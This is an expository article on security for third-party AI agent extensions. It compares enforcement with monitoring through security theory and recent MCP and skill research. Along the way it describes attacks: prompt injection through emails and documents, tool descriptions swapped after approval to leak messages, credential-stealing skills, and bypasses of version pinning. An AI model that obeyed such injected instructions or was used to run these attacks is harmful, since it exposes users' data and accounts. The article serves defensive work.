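# Monitoring versus enforcement for third-party extensions of AI agents

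## Third-party extensions and the access they receive

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose the actions it takes in other systems on a person's behalf. It might read a file, query a database, send a message or run a program. Agents ship with limited abilities, and third parties add many others through extensions, which can be software or instructions. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, likens extension marketplaces to an app store for actions instead of content.

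An extension needs access to be useful. One that files invoices must be able to open them, and it often runs with the user's own access to files, accounts and networks. Whoever lets an extension run has two kinds of control over it. Enforcement stops actions outside the extension's permissions before they take effect. Monitoring records and examines what the extension does but does not itself stop it.

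### How an agent calls a tool

A language model by itself produces only text. The host, the application that runs the agent and connects it to extensions, turns some of that text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the host sends the model the user's request and a set of tool definitions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one function of an extension. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then answers the user or makes another call.

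The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A tool call can be very short. One sample from the project that maintains the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names a tool, "search", and supplies one argument, the query "otters".

The model only issues requests for other software to carry out, so the host can check each request and refuse it. But the check covers only the request, not the code it runs. A call to reconcile the May invoices might run code that opens one folder or code that reads the whole disk, and the call would look the same in either case.

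Results also enter the agent's context as text, alongside the user's instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an inbox, where an attacker can put instructions in the body of a message that the agent reads. So an agent may request an operation because the user asked for it, a tool description recommends it, or a document contains a hidden instruction. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that none of these reasons establishes the authority to carry out the operation.

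### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

Vendors use the word "plugin" loosely, as *@skills* (2026) documents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that bundles skills with MCP servers and other parts. OpenAI's Codex application lists plugins and skills side by side, and the code editor Cursor has seven parallel categories, including plugins. For security, where the code runs and under whose account matter more than what the extension is called.

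An in-process plugin is code that the host loads into its own running program. OpenClaw, an agent framework with a public marketplace, uses such plugins. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, native plugins can add tools, background services and hooks, which are functions that run when some event occurs. The advisory *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*, on Vulners, states that these plugins run with the same operating-system privileges as the OpenClaw process. The host has a record of what a plugin has registered, but the plugin's code is not isolated from the host. A plugin that opens a file directly makes no tool call for the host to inspect.

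A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a separate program, local or remote, that offers tools to an agent. Under the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and handles consent. It opens one connection per server, keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. Every tool call and result passes through the host, so the host has access to both.

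That separation applies only to messages, and a local server can reach much more. The host starts the server as a subprocess, which may have privileges equivalent to the host's. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Even in *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime built around explicit permissions, starting a trusted local MCP server still runs native code under the host's account. If the host saves its transcripts in the user's home directory, a local server can probably read the conversation that the protocol withholds from it.

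A remote MCP server runs on its provider's machines and cannot directly access the user's disk. What it can access depends on which accounts the user has connected to it. The host can observe the request and the response, but not what the provider does with the data in between.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, explains that MCP covers how an agent communicates with an external tool process, while the skill format covers how to package a unit of expertise in a directory. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. When the model selects a skill as relevant to the request, the agent reads the skill's main instruction file,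 SKILL.md, into the context. It then opens further files or runs bundled scripts as the instructions direct. Only a script's output enters the context, never its source code. The host receives a command such as "python extract.py" and the model receives what the script printed, but neither the command nor the output shows which files the script opened or which addresses it contacted.

A skill's scripts run with the same privileges as the agent's command line, which vary by deployment. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code. (A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach.) Claude Code has since gained optional isolation modes. Some skills contain no code, only instructions that the agent carries out with its ordinary tools. Every call is then visible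 to the host, but there may be no sign of which skill prompted it.

### An invoice extension and its grant

In a hypothetical example, a finance team wants an invoice extension that lets its agent pull totals from supplier invoices and file the attachments. The extension may read one mail folder, write to one shared directory and send mail through one provider. It may not access anything else in the mailbox, on the computer or on the network.

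That list is the extension's grant, the set of actions and resources someone has permitted it to use. Real grants are similar. In an example from *AgentBound* (2025), a user lets one MCP server read a code directory and write to a single README file, and lets another fetch pages from an address the user specifies.

A written grant does not itself limit what an extension can access. If the invoice extension runs as a local MCP server without a sandbox, its process can typically open any file the user can open. For skills, Li and colleagues call this mismatch a consent gap. The user approves what the description declares, but the skill receives all of the agent's capabilities in all future sessions.

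### How extensions cause harm

Some extensions are malicious from the start. An invoice extension could do its advertised job well while also copying the user's mailbox to the extension's author. Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. The user approved the skill once, and it could then read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

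Other extensions change after approval. The US National Security Agency (NSA) information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a case in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already used a trusted WhatsApp extension. The server's tool descriptions were harmless at installation, but after its second use the server replaced them with descriptions that manipulated the agent's MCP client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. Skills have a similar weakness because approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a fixed version of its content. The approval therefore still holds after someone modifies the skill, even if that person has taken over an honest author's account.

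An extension whose code is sound and not malicious can also carry out an attacker's instructions when they appear in text it handles. For example, a message in the invoice folder might contain instructions for the agent to forward last quarter's invoices to a new address. The extension would then read and send mail as its permissions allow.

Some extensions are just faulty. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page lists both deliberate attacks and bugs in legitimate servers as possible causes of irrecoverable data loss. For example, an invoice extension that names files by date alone would overwrite all but the last invoice of each day.

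Reading an extension's code before installation gives a defender a fair chance of catching a malicious author and some chance of catching a bug. It can't catch problems introduced in later updates, and it may miss an attack that arrives in a hostile email, because the code itself contains nothing malicious. These cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In a scenario that Bouzoukas sketches, a finance team's agent forwards a confidential attachment, a supplier calls about it a week later, and nobody can produce a clear record of which extension ran, what it accessed or what it sent. The extension might have been malicious or only badly designed.

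### Where the controls act

Both controls can act at several points in an extension's life. Two pieces of equipment recur. A gateway is a program between agent and extensions that checks and records every tool call passing through it. An audit log is a lasting record of who did what, when, under which permission and with what result. For the invoice extension, the options look like this:

| Stage | Enforcement | Monitoring |
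|---|---|---|
| Before installation | The host refuses any version that the team has not approved | A scanner examines the files, and the team records the version it approved |
| At the tool call | The gateway refuses a request to save a file outside the shared directory | The gateway records the tool, its arguments and the user's request |
| During execution | A sandbox stops the process from opening other files or contacting other addresses | The operating system records the files opened and the addresses contacted |
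| Afterwards | The team withdraws the grant, which stops future actions only | An investigator traces the action to an extension, a version and a request |

Enforcement has to happen before an action takes effect. For example, a message can't be blocked once it has left the mail provider. Monitoring can start just as early, but it doesn't help until a person or program reads the record, and the record has to contain the right information. Bouzoukas wants a marketplace's own records to show what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped.

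### From MCP's release to the NSA's diagnosis

Earlier extensions had tighter limits. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023, ran entirely on their providers' servers. They could perform only the operations declared in a typed manifest, and they went through a mandatory review before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. Li and colleagues compare plugins of this type with MCP and skills, and conclude that each new mechanism loosened constraints to gain expressiveness.

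Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before then, connecting M applications to N tools required up to M × N custom integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support the standard only once. Developers created 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited by Surapani and colleagues. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that Claude's own directory listed over 950 MCP servers by then, with millions of daily users.

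Skills made extensions even easier to create, since writing one takes no programming. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have adopted it. Community marketplaces soon held hundreds of thousands of skills. The major marketplaces require no security review, and Li and colleagues report that a single campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one of them in February 2026.

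In May 2026 the NSA concluded that MCP's spread had outpaced its security model, largely because the protocol leaves so much to implementers. MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity, and its components can process data without access control. Many implementations omit authentication, and those that include it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to update or delete. A server can often change its capabilities or data access after the user approves it, without a new approval. The specification offered basic guidance on audit logs, and many implementations recorded minimal operational data or none. In one of the NSA's examples, users gave the GitHub MCP server blanket access to act on their behalf, so malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

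The NSA cites the November 2025 version of the specification, which was revised in July 2026. The revision tightened authorization for services that use it by requiring a client to check which authorization server issued a response before acting on it. It also abolished protocol-level sessions, which removes the risk of an attacker hijacking one. Most of the diagnosis still holds. Authorization remains optional, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs notes. The Model Context Protocol project has standardized the identifiers that let a trace follow one tool call from the host through the server and onward, which should help investigators. But it has also deprecated the protocol's built-in logging feature and now points developers to outside tools, such as the tracing standard OpenTelemetry.

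*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai, argues that the revision shifts security decisions from the protocol to developers and operators. Akamai sells protection for MCP and so has an interest in this claim, but the release notes support it, at least on logging.

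## What can be prevented and what can only be recorded

A mechanism can stop some breaches of a grant before they do harm, but it can at most record others. Computer scientists worked out much of this distinction decades before AI agents existed. Their results apply to extensions because an extension is a program that acts with someone else's access.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force sought a way to process classified and unclassified information on one shared computer. Some users would have no clearance, and some would write their own programs. The panel saw the main threat as a malicious user who already had access to the machine. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, other programs or devices against the user's permissions. The check also covers programs written by someone else that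 run on the user's behalf, as extensions do today.

A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test thoroughly. The panel cared about size because operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more. Much of that code had full privileges, and nobody could verify all of it.

Common ways of running extensions fail at least one of these requirements. An in-process plugin may be able to alter the host code meant to check it, and a gateway misses any file that a local MCP server opens without a tool call. The operating system's kernel is better placed, since programs normally have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. But a modern kernel is too large for anyone to check in full.

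*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among its eight design principles for protection mechanisms. This principle requires a check on every access to every object. It also requires the system to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and to update any remembered approval when someone's authority changes. For example, a host that stores an "always allow" answer has to discard it when the team narrows the permission. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by checking each tool call as it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

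Another of the principles, least privilege, requires every program to run with only the privileges its job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default and listing the exceptions. If someone leaves a needed host off a list of permitted hosts, the extension stops working and a user complains. A host missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed, because the extension keeps working.

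### Records in place of locks

Reliable records might sometimes replace prevention altogether, an idea that Saltzer and Schroeder call compromise recording. One of their examples is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to use it will notice. Another is a tactical plan. If commanders know the enemy has a copy, they can draw up a different plan, which makes the stolen one worthless.

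Saltzer and Schroeder had reservations about recording tampering instead of preventing it in computers, where designers rarely tried this. A break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any other damage and erase the stored records of tampering. The objection applies to a local MCP server without a sandbox, which can usually edit a log in the user's home directory. Sending the records to a machine that the extension can't write to solves much of this problem.

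It doesn't help with information that keeps its value after a theft. The tactical plan is a favorable case because the commanders can replace it. A finance team can replace a stolen password, but not its suppliers' confidential prices.

### What a mechanism can enforce by watching and halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider called this execution monitoring, but it is a form of enforcement because the mechanism halts the program.

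An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, such as opening a file or sending a message. The mechanism has only the steps so far to go on. It has no information about what the program will do next, or about what the program would have done with different input. This restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways:

- The rule must apply to each execution separately, without comparing it with others.
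- Once a partial execution has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The mechanism can't wait for a repair, because the program might stop before making it.
- Any execution that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens. For the formal version, let Γ be the set of executions that obey the rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of an execution σ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every σ,

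σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. Schneider proved that no mechanism of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

The mechanism can still take history into account. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", can enforce it. Reading a file moves the automaton into the second state, after which any attempt to send a message halts the program.

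This works only if the person who writes the rule has identified every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep in the system. For instance, an extension that can fetch web pages can send data out by including the data in the address it requests.

Several such mechanisms can run together, and the combination enforces all of their rules. For example, a sandbox can enforce the part of a grant that covers files and network addresses while a gateway enforces limits on tool calls.

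### Actions that a mechanism can only observe

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because waiting too long is a definite bad event. But an enforcement mechanism can only halt the program, which doesn't stop time from passing, so it can't prevent the violation.

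*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into controllable ones, which a mechanism can prevent, and only-observable ones, such as clock ticks, which it can detect but not prevent.

Two rules illustrate the difference between what a mechanism can prevent and what it can only record. The first forbids any login for at least three time units after a failed attempt. A mechanism can enforce this rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed, even though it can't prevent the failed attempt or speed up the clock. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If no delivery comes in that time, the next tick of the clock breaks the rule. A mechanism can't stop the clock, so it can only detect that the delivery is late.

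A rule is enforceable in this setting only if every violation results from an action that the mechanism can control. Basin and colleagues also require the mechanism to stop every execution that breaks the rule (soundness) and never to stop one that complies (transparency). They show that, for rules that a finite automaton can express, an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable, but no algorithm can do this for the broader class of rules that context-free grammars can express.

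The location of the mechanism determines which of an extension's actions can be controlled. If a local MCP server runs without a sandbox while the operating system logs its activity, its file accesses can be observed but not controlled. Running the server in a sandbox makes it possible to control them. If the server is remote, the host can control only which data it sends to the server.

### Four rules for the invoice extension

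Suppose the finance team wants its invoice extension to follow four rules:

- It must never contact an unlisted host.
- It must eventually delete every working copy of an invoice.
- None of its output may depend on a secret.
- It may pay only the right supplier, assuming the team has added payments to the grant.

The ban on unlisted hosts is a safety property. An extension violates it at a definite step, when it tries to connect, and a sandbox that controls every network route can block that attempt. But the ban restricts only destinations. The mail provider is a listed host, so the extension could still send confidential files through it.

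The deletion rule is not a safety property, because however long a copy has existed, the extension might still delete it later. Adding a 30-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, but it is still unenforceable for the same reason as the delivery deadline. The team could instead have the host do the deleting, by letting the extension keep working copies only in a directory that the host erases every night. The sandbox can enforce that limit on where the extension writes.

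After Schneider, researchers modeled mechanisms that can insert their own actions, as the host does here, and proved that such mechanisms can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. But the host can't erase a copy on a remote provider's server.

The rule about secrets concerns information flow, and a mechanism that watches a single execution can't determine whether the extension obeys it. Suppose a message in the mail folder states the company's bank balance. A malicious extension might name a filed invoice "March-1" if the balance is above a million dollars and "March-01" if it is below. Either filename looks harmless on its own. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the extension did with what it would have done if the balance had been different.

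The team could enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as no output at all after the extension has read the secret. Schneider points out that mechanisms said to prevent information flow actually enforce stricter rules of this kind. Such rules also block harmless actions, so an extension that has to read mail before it can file anything would become almost useless.

Another option is to analyze the program before it runs, as compilers and theorem provers do, to learn about all its possible executions. This helps little with a skill written in plain language, because the model can carry out the same instructions differently each time. Some agent systems instead label data and track where it goes.

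A gateway can refuse a payment, since it is a single step, but deciding whether the payment is going to the right supplier is difficult. Schneider's mechanisms need a test that a computer can apply to the next step and the history so far. Whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts that may not be in the computer, such as whether the goods arrived. The team can enforce substitutes, such as a list of approved bank accounts and a limit on each payment, but an approved supplier could still send a false invoice for an amount under the limit. A person or a classifier would have to judge whether the invoice is genuine, and either will sometimes be wrong.

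### Rules and judgments, blocking and recording

People often equate prevention with blocking and detection with recording. But how a control decides and what it does with the decision are separate choices:

| | Blocks the action | Records the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | A sandbox refuses a connection to an unlisted host | A gateway marks every payment above a set amount in the audit log but lets it through |
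| **Fallible judgment** | A classifier stops an email that looks like a leak | A classifier flags the email for an analyst and lets it through |

A prevention-based control allows or refuses actions by a rule fixed in advance. A detection-based control classifies something as harmful or not, and may then block it or raise an alarm. A classifier that blocks emails therefore uses detection for prevention. Like a sandbox, it acts before the harm occurs, but it can mistake a leak for an ordinary message, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee Schneider analyzed. An attacker might reword an email until the classifier passes it, whereas rewording would not get it past a list of permitted hosts.

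Mistakes also do more harm when a system blocks actions than when it only records them. If a classifier flags a harmless invoice, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if it blocks the invoice, the payment could be late. A fixed rule that is too strict can cause the same problem, so a team might set a new rule to only record for a few weeks before allowing it to block.

### Relying on accountability

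Because a mechanism can't fully enforce so many of the rules, security might have to rely more on records and punishment. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) argues that security works this way outside computers. Most houses are easy to break into, but they are safe enough because burglars get caught and punished often enough to make the crime unattractive. An attacker compares the expected gain with the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability. Much stronger defenses exist, such as safe deposit boxes, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them for very little.

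Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers are "more important than prevention". In slides for a later talk, *Retroactive security*, he says more bluntly that "Access control doesn't work." He recommends concentrating on things that actually happened rather than the many things that might happen.

In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) designed a system that permits some actions the rules don't already allow and has an administrator review them afterwards. Povey calls this optimistic access control. In Povey's example, an employee with an urgent deadline arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator is away, and the employee doesn't have permission to fix it. Povey would class the fix as questionable, a category between legitimate actions, which the rules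 already allow, and dangerous ones, which the system must always refuse.

Povey attaches strict conditions to this. The system must authenticate every user. Each operation must write enough information to an append-only log for an administrator to reconstruct it, and must come with a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. Povey also assumes that users are generally trustworthy and seldom need the exception. His Solaris prototype uses a reference monitor that intercepts programs' requests to the operating system. So even this permissive design depends on enforcement, both to refuse dangerous actions and to keep the log complete.

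Hospitals have long used a similar arrangement, because denying access could lead to a patient's death. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes "break-the-glass" access, in which a clinician overrides the normal controls in an emergency. The clinician has to justify the access, the system logs it, and someone reviews it later.

Some evidence suggests that accountability changes behavior in hospitals. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (2022) describes a nonrandomized trial in which employees who had opened patient data without authorization received an email warning. The warnings were 95% effective in preventing repeated unauthorized access. But they came only after a first offense and went to people the hospital could identify and discipline.

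Exceptions can also become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway in which 12,298 employees, about 45% of all users, used self-authorization to open about half of 100,000 patient records. At that volume, reviewers would struggle to examine every case or to spot improper access.

The case for accountability is much weaker when an extension comes from an unknown publisher. Suppose that a stolen mailbox is worth $10,000 to an attacker and that punishment would cost the attacker the equivalent of $200,000. Deterrence then requires a chance of punishment above 5%. A hospital can probably reach that level with its own staff, and a company may reach it with a vendor that has signed a contract. A publisher who used a false name and lives in another country probably faces a much smaller chance of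 punishment. Lampson acknowledges in the article's abstract that network attackers are hard even to find, let alone punish.

Even an accurate audit log may not identify the person responsible. If an attacker has taken over an honest author's account, the log leads to the honest author. If the extension followed instructions hidden in an email, the log may lead only to a disposable address. The team can still use the log to remove the extension and work out what it accessed, but the attacker loses little.

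Irreversible harm is a problem even when the publisher is known. Lampson accepts that recovery helps a lot with damaged or unavailable data but not with secrecy. Similarly, Povey says that accounting and financial systems need strict control because of the risk of fraud, while the optimistic approach may suit collaborative and urgent work such as health care.

The finance team can use Povey's requirement for a compensating action to decide which actions to control in advance. Povey suggests that even an untrusted program could be allowed to write files if the system can detect and reverse the changes. The invoice extension could file attachments freely in the shared directory, as long as the host keeps earlier versions where the extension can't reach them. An email to an outside address has no compensating action, and a payment to a fraudster may not have one either, so the team needs to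 control both before they happen.

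## Writing down what an extension may do

Both enforcement and monitoring need a statement of what an extension may do. A sandbox can't block access to a file unless someone has listed the files it should allow. An analyst who sees in the audit log that an invoice extension opened a password file needs to know whether it was allowed to. MCP servers usually come with only a description in ordinary language, which a program can't check.

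### A vocabulary of capabilities

In *AgentBound*, Bühler and colleagues propose a format for such statements, AgentManifest, which they modeled on the permissions that Android apps declare. The developer of an MCP server ships it with a manifest, a short file that describes the server in a sentence and lists the capabilities it needs. A capability is a general kind of access, and the developer chooses from 18 of them:

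| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Connect to other machines, accept connections, use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys.

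To build the vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from research papers and matched each one to Android permissions. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, merged similar ones and added some that desktop programs need. They conclude that the vocabulary covers everything real servers do. That is partly because the "run commands" capability is so broad. For example, a few servers control a phone through a command-line tool, and "run commands" covers whatever they do with it.

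AgentManifest denies access by default, so a server can receive only the kinds of access listed in its manifest. But a capability such as "read files" is still too general to offer much protection, so when the server runs, the user turns each capability into a concrete permission, such as read-only access to one directory or a connection to one address. Developers can fill in values that never change, such as the address of the only service a server uses. Users must approve values that vary, such as a new working directory, on each run. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox, the framework's enforcement component, aborts the run.

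This division of work makes sense because the developer knows that the server reads files but not where each customer keeps them. The finance team knows where its invoices are but may not be able to tell from the source code what access the server needs. Default denial does not stop a malicious developer from listing more access than the server needs, so the team still has to notice if an invoice tool requests the microphone.

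### A manifest for the invoice extension

Suppose the invoice extension is a local MCP server that receives its mail password through an environment variable. Its manifest could look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Extracts totals from supplier invoices, files the attachments and sends mail.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
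  ]
}
```

The finance team then supplies the concrete permissions. Each of them allows more than the team intended:

| Capability | Concrete permission | Excess access |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to other machines | The mail provider's server | Every folder in the mailbox |
| Write files | The shared directory, read-write | Reading, and perhaps deleting, colleagues' files there |
| Read environment variables | The variable that holds the mail password | Anything else the password opens |

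The file permission is too broad because AgentManifest's only options for a directory are read-only and read-write access. The vocabulary separates writing from deleting, but an enforcement engine may treat them as the same action. The team could solve most of this problem by giving the extension its own subdirectory.

The mailbox is harder to restrict because a manifest describes what a process may do on the user's computer, where the mailbox is just a network address. Only the mail provider can limit which folders the password opens. If the provider doesn't offer that, the team could forward supplier invoices to a separate mailbox that contains nothing else. So the team has to write its grant in at least two places, the manifest and the mail account's settings.

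### How well language models write manifests

Existing servers don't have manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from the source code and documentation. One model drafted five manifests for each server and another merged them. The sample came from a directory of about 6,000 MCP servers. The researchers chose the 300 with the most GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and could download 296.

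According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers need to connect to other machines, 79.6% to read environment variables, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write files. The models generated the manifests from the servers' code, so these figures don't measure what the servers did when running.

At least 37% of the servers need all three kinds of access, because that is the smallest possible overlap of the first three groups. A program that steals passwords needs the same three, so the list of capabilities can't distinguish it from an ordinary server. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the concrete permissions.

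To check the manifests, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About 74% never replied. Developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4, and 4 were still under discussion. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. With so few decisions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

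No developer named a missing capability, but some approvals were only a few words long, so this is weak evidence that nothing was missing. The objections were more informative. One developer pointed out that a server needed only certain environment variables, not all of them. Another said a server did not need to read files because it only called online services.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. Of 816 entries (17 capabilities for each server), 787 matched, or 96.4%. That figure overstates how accurate the generated manifests are, because a typical server needs only a few capabilities and most of the matches are for capabilities it doesn't need. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the handwritten ones, and the other 20 had at least one error.

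Most of the errors were the safer kind. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out a capability that the human had included, and default denial would soon reveal the omission. In the other six, the manifest would have given a server access it didn't need.

Each researcher took eight hours to write the manifests for 24 servers by hand, or about 20 minutes per server. That is manageable for a team with only a few extensions, but a marketplace with thousands would probably have to start from generated drafts.

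### Extensions with more access than they need

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, searched for MCP servers that could access files although their main function had nothing to do with files. Their tool, MCP-FSD, cataloged 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 of them, of which 787 (16.4%) appeared to fit this description. The researchers treat this as a coarse signal, since a server that stores facts for an agent may legitimately need to save them to disk.

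Their attack tests provide better evidence. For each tool they tested, MCP-FSD inferred which files the tool should need and planted a fake password file outside that area. It then ran three checks:

1. Without a sandbox, an attack had to make the tool return the fake password.
2. In a sandbox that allowed only the inferred files, an ordinary request had to work.
3. In the same sandbox, the attack had to fail.

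In 38 of the 150 cases the researchers confirmed, the attack got past a check on file locations that the developer had written. A developer's promise to stay within a directory therefore doesn't replace a limit enforced from outside the extension.

The second check suggests that the access was unnecessary, because the tool did its job without it. But one ordinary request doesn't test everything a tool can do, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate the inferred limits were. The 150 cases also don't show how common the problem is among MCP servers in general, because the researchers tested only candidates that already looked vulnerable.

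One case was in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A tool for adding files to a project also accepted files from elsewhere on the computer, and a second tool could then return their contents to the agent. An attacker who influenced the file name, perhaps through a document the agent had read, could get the user's private keys. A user who approved the call would have thought it involved files in the project. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw.

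*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that is meant to find risky access before a server is installed. It searches the server's code and tool descriptions for signs of activities such as running commands or writing files. It can also run the server in a sandbox and record what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyze. Running the servers flagged all nine. The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

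mcp-sec-audit identifies what a server can do but doesn't determine whether the server needs to do it. In one scenario from the mcp-sec-audit paper, the tool rates a finance server's ability to read files as high risk, even though the server exists to read local reports. A team could still use the output as an inventory to compare with the manifest. If the invoice extension's manifest doesn't list running commands but the sandbox records the extension running one, either the manifest is incomplete or the extension is doing something it shouldn't.

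Neither study covers permissions on online accounts. These can be just as excessive, as in the NSA's example of a GitHub extension with blanket access. A sandbox around the extension wouldn't help there, because the excess permissions are on the account.

### Coarse and fine permissions

A narrow permission, such as access to one address instead of the whole network, can stop attacks that a broad one would allow. Bühler and colleagues tested malicious servers, including a Google Maps extension that secretly sent its requests to another address. A maps extension needs network access, so a general network permission would have let these requests through, but a permission limited to Google's address blocked them.

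AgentManifest gives all of a server's tools the same permissions, so a tool that only extracts invoice totals could also write files. Huang and colleagues propose that MCP let each tool declare which files it may read and write. The host could show this declaration to the user before approval and enforce it afterwards. In the Git case, this would have confined the file-adding tool to the project's own directory.

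But fine-grained permissions take more work to maintain. Suppose the finance team keeps each month's invoices in a separate directory and allows the extension to use only the current one. The extension then needs a new approval every month. Ten extensions with five such permissions each would generate 600 requests a year, and users who tire of them may set rules that allow everything. A permission for the parent directory would avoid the requests but expose every past invoice.

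*AgentBound* does not measure whether ordinary users would choose a narrow directory or just select their home folder, because one tester gave all the approvals in its security experiments.

A reasonable compromise is to make a permission fine-grained when its value rarely changes or when the harm would be hard to reverse. The mail provider's address meets both conditions. Write access to the invoice directory can be coarser if the host keeps earlier versions of the files. Some developers who reviewed the generated manifests also suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, so that a team could refuse the optional ones and know that the extension's main function would still work.

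### Pinning the approved version

Attackers have changed extensions on a large scale after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names, left the copies harmless until they had many downloads, and then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and access keys and send them out. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, counting repeat installations by the same user.

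The usual defense is version pinning, in which the host installs only the version that someone reviewed. A version number isn't enough to identify that version, because a publisher may be able to put different code under the same number. A hash, a short string computed from the content itself, is safer because any change to the content produces a different hash. Git gives each saved snapshot of a project a hash, normally 40 characters long. If a marketplace records the hash of the reviewed snapshot, later changes by the publisher shouldn't affect people who install from that marketplace.

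This works only if the host checks the hash. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents did not: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the snapshot with the pinned hash but never verified which one it received. Git lets a project's owner give other code a label that looks exactly like a hash. Three of the agents could follow that label, install the other code and report that they had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

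Users did not have to do anything for the attack to work. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace pinned a newer version, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. Marketplaces couldn't fully prevent this because the agent fetches the code.

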